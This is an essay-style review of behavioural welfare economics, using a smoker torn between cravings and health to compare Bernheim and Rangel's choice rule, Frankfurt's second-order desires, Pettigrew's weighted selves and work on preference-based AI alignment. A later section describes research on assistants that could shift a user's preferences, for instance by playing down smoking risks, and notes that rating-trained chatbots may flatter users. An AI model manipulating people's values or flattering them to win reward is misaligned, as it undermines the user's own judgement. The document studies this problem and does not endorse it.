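The time of asking is what Bernheim and Rangel call an *ancillary condition*, which may affect the choice but isn't part of what the person gets. If an analyst removed the conflict by treating "a cigarette he chooses at noon" and "a cigarette he chooses at breakfast" as different options, a cigarette that a friend chose for him would be a third option, and none of his own choices would show whether he wants it.

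The rule also works when choices form a cycle, as they do for the woman choosing between the taxi, the bicycle and the bus. When all three are available, she takes the taxi. She never takes the bicycle when she could have a taxi, or the bus when she could have the bicycle, so the rule ranks the taxi above the bicycle and the bicycle above the bus. It doesn't rank the bus against the taxi, because she has taken each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule's rankings never form a cycle, provided that the person would pick something from every menu. If they did, every option in the cycle would rank below another, and the person could pick nothing from a menu of them all. They also prove that any other rule that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options.

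An obvious objection is that the rule offers no guidance where the smoker needs it. Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to discard some choices, but they want a justification. The analyst could discard the noon choice because the smoker makes it under temptation, or could equally discard the breakfast choice because he can't properly appreciate a cigarette that far in advance. They conclude that choices alone can't settle which one to discard.

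A lot also depends on how the analyst classifies the craving. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what makes food worth having, not as an ancillary condition. If craving is like hunger, a man who refuses cigarettes when he has no craving and accepts them when he does isn't contradicting himself. The conflict remains only if at breakfast he turns down the noon cigarette, knowing that he will crave it then.

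### Using a model to find mistakes

The rule can also give advice when it shouldn't. Suppose the shop where the smoker buys cigarettes also sells nicotine patches, but he has never noticed them. He has bought cigarettes every time patches were available, so by the rule he has unambiguously chosen cigarettes over patches. A model of his attention would imply that he never compared the two. Bernheim and Rangel could discard these choices, but they would need the model to justify doing so.

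In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti argue for judging welfare with a model of how the person chooses, though they acknowledge that this has its own problems. Their earlier paper, *Categorize then choose*, offers such a model, in which people sort options into categories before choosing. The smoker, for example, might dismiss everything on the pharmacy shelf as medicine for sick people. The model rules out certain reversals of choice, so an analyst can test it before relying on it.

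If the model treats giving in to the craving as a mistake, the friend should keep the smoker's lighter. If it treats relief from the craving as one of the smoker's motives, the friend has to weigh that relief against the smoker's health.

A better-fitting model may not settle which motives count as the person's preferences. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, describes research that models people's welfare and the forces that lead them to unwise decisions. These forces include false beliefs, psychological factors, and preferences for things that the researcher judges irrelevant to welfare. An analyst can find evidence that the smoker has a false belief, but deciding that his enjoyment of a cigarette doesn't count is a value judgement, even if it appears in the model as one more term.

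*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects to the whole project of removing errors to find true preferences. It argues that the method treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If we took away a smoker's cravings, habits and impatience, there might be no complete set of preferences left.

This objection is weaker when the problem is simple ignorance, since telling the smoker about patches doesn't require believing in an inner agent. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) defends the view that people are better off when they get what they would prefer if they were well informed. That view easily handles his ignorance of patches but doesn't settle the noon choice, because he knows as much about lung cancer at noon as at breakfast.

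In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) find no consensus on how to make such inferences, and argue that theorists must state the values they rely on. They warn that defining welfare in advance may violate *normative individualism*, the principle that judgements about a person's good should start from that person's own values. A friend who withholds the lighter simply because they believe health matters most would be defining welfare in advance. Their alternative, "consumer autonomy", is a weaker version of the principle that people are the best judges of their own welfare.

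### Wants the person endorses

The smoker may have a view about which of his desires he should act on. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have *second-order desires*, or desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him. If the smoker is like this, the craving is his in one sense, but he doesn't want to act on it. Someone who follows the desires the smoker endorses would keep the lighter.

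A person can also want to change without disowning what he wants now. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. Giang would like to value seriousness a little less and frivolity a little more, without giving up his taste for seriousness. Similarly, a smoker may want smoking to matter less to him without thinking that every cigarette is a failure. Asking which motives he endorses then doesn't clearly settle whether his desire for a particular cigarette counts as his preference.

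Critics ask why a desire should have authority just because it is about another desire. The smoker's wish to be free of his craving may come from fear of his doctor's disapproval, and he may wish that he were less afraid of it. Appealing to this third-level desire doesn't end the argument, since he could have doubts about it too. A defender can answer that the wish has authority if he would still hold it after thinking about where it came from. That is plausible, but the analyst can't tell from his purchases what he would conclude.

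*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) avoids some of this by looking at plans instead of single choices. The test, as *Which Option is Best for Me* explains, is whether someone's whole pattern of consumption expresses a value he is committed to. It applies only in some cases, chiefly to people who admit to a problem with self-control. A smoker committed to his health might plan to have one cigarette at each family wedding, and the friend could then lend him a lighter at a wedding but not on other days.

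### Past, present and future selves

Endorsement can change too, and the smoker may one day stop caring whether he quits. Pettigrew faced this problem when deciding whether to adopt a child. He had seen friends become parents and start to value time with their children above time with him and others, and he expected his own values might shift the same way. He proposes that someone in this position should use their current beliefs about what will happen, but judge the outcomes by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves.

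Suppose the smoker is deciding at breakfast whether to enrol in a strict course that would make him quit. Compared with carrying on, his present self values enrolling at +4. The self who will endure the cravings values it at −6, and the later self who wants neither values it at 0. With equal weights, the average is (4 − 6 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ −0.67, so he shouldn't enrol. If his present self gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the weighted average is 2 − 1.5 + 0 = 0.5, so he should.

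The result therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew spends the second half of the book on how to set them. The average also assumes that we can compare one self's +4 with another's −6. We could put selves on a common scale by scoring each self's worst outcome 0 and its best 1. With only these two outcomes, giving the present self and the craving self equal weights would then make the smoker indifferent.

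Giving all the weight to later selves has a different problem, because some choices create the selves that approve of them. Pettigrew's example is Deborah, who has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but there will be no such risk if she waits three months. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love that particular child so much that she won't wish she had, but few people would think this a good reason not to wait.

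The same problem affects a common test for *nudges*, small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. A nudge passes if people approve of it afterwards. Paul and Sunstein pointed out in 2019 that this test gives the wrong answer when people approve only because the nudge changed their values. Pettigrew has since looked for a better test based on his weighted average. He also argues in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that philosophers have hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy. A friend who followed Pettigrew's average would sometimes have to act against what the smoker wants both now and at noon.

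### Helpers that can change what people want

A helper who can influence the smoker's wants is also tempted to make them easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this for AI assistants in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They add the person's *cognitive state*, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the usual framework of states, actions and rewards. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can move the person from one state to another. They call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have.

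The numbers from their example of an assistant that can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist also work for the smoker. Each day, an assistant can play down the risks of smoking or do nothing. While the smoker is worried about his health, he values having the risks played down at −100. Once he is reassured, he values it at +100. Doing nothing is worth 0 and lets his worry return. Suppose the assistant adds up his satisfaction as he feels it each day. If it plays down the risks every day, it counts −100 on the first day and +100 on each later day. Over three days or more, this gives it the highest total.

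Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an assistant could have. The table applies them to a smoker who starts out worried.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the assistant does | General weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His self on each day | Reassures him, if it plans at least three days ahead | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | His self at the end | Reassures him, even if it plans only one day ahead | Ignores all earlier objections |
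| Initial reward | His self at the start | Nothing | Would keep him reassured for good if he started that way |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the assistant | Nothing | Can't help him improve on how he would have developed anyway, and may still influence him badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | His self on each day, but his wants must develop as they would have without the assistant | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |
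| Myopic reward | His self today, ignoring the future | Nothing | Less capable, and still uses influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | Depends on the designer | The designer has to know which self is right |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |

The last objective allows a policy only if every possible self considers it at least as good as inaction. Among those policies, it selects one that can't be improved for one self without making another worse off. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, it allows action only where there is no disagreement, and it has the same drawback.

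Doing nothing looks right in this example, but suppose the assistant can take him to a support group instead. He dreads going while he is still a contented smoker, valuing it at −100, but values it at +100 once he has started. The numbers are the same as before, so any objective that favours taking him to the group also favours playing down the risks. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling their own example with a more attractive kind of influence, and conclude that the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right objective. Pettigrew's average isn't one of the eight, but it has the same problem. With equal weights on the two selves, the assistant is indifferent in both stories, and any extra weight on the later self makes it act in both.

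Serving the smoker's initial wish can also change him. If an assistant helps him quit, he may stop caring about having quit, and the assistant may go on congratulating him for years. Carroll and colleagues give a worse case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep him writing even though he hated it.

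The assistant's planning horizon matters, but no choice of horizon removes the problem. A short horizon rules out influence that takes a long time or brings its benefits late. Planning further ahead can reveal harms that a short horizon misses, such as when clickbait attracts readers today but loses their trust later.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing AI systems resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the first. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers resemble the second, which may help to explain why they flatter users. These comparisons are loose. The worked examples are all tiny, but they only have to show that each objective can fail. They show this even when the assistant is given every reward function and how it changes, so better inference wouldn't remove the difficulty. The analysis assumes that "doing nothing" has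 a clear meaning, which is doubtful for an assistant the smoker already consults every day. It also has no direct way to represent a wish about one's own wants. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another, which would add something like Frankfurt's second-order desires.

### Motives that aren't preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues question whether preferences are the right thing to look for. They argue that people build preferences out of reasons and values when they need to choose. The smoker may value his independence, his health, and the ten minutes outside with a friend at work, without having a fixed way to weigh them against each other. If he has never compared them, he may have no preference between smoking and quitting until somebody asks, and an analyst who reports a single number for its strength has partly made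 that number up.

A person's reasons also help explain why he might change his mind. Suppose he smokes because it calms him, and then learns that each cigarette mostly relieves the craving left by the last one. That undermines his reason for smoking, so we would expect him to reconsider. We couldn't predict this if we knew only that smoking had a reward of 3 for him.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the people affected by an AI assistant should negotiate the standards of a good assistant, and that the assistant should follow those standards instead of maximising its user's preferences. For the smoker, such standards might include telling him the truth about the risks, asking what he wants help with, and not exploiting his cravings. They present this as a research agenda, not a decisive argument.

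A defender of preferences can reply that the theory of informed preferences already covers the smoker who learns why cigarettes calm him, since it counts what he would want once he knew. Preferences can also be incomplete. An analyst could give smoking a range of values instead of one number, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves list this among the alternatives. A harder objection is that people will negotiate standards according to what they want, so the standards still seem to depend on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that people who disagree about smoking may still agree on how an assistant should treat a smoker. This seems right for honesty, but less so for whether the assistant should withhold the lighter.

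### What the analyst should report

An analyst who reports one reward function for the smoker has chosen among these disputed positions without saying so. A more useful report would list the motives that fit his behaviour, such as a craving that distorts his choices or a desire for relief that competes with his concern for his health. It would include the assumption behind each motive, for example that he discounts hyperbolically, and the evidence that could count against that assumption. If several strengths of craving fit about equally well, it would give the range.

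The report should then identify the decisions that depend on which wants count. Whether to tell the smoker about the patches hardly depends on this, since he can ignore them and will choose knowing more. Whether to withhold the lighter does, because withholding it helps him if the craving is a mistake or a want he disowns, but otherwise deprives him of something he values. Whether he should enrol in the strict course also depends on how much weight his craving self should get, so the report should give the weight at which the advice changes. In the earlier example, if his later self keeps a third of the weight, he should enrol only if his present self has more than 40%.

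Where possible, the smoker should judge for himself which inferred motives count as his preferences, and the analyst should record when he did so, because he may answer differently at another time.
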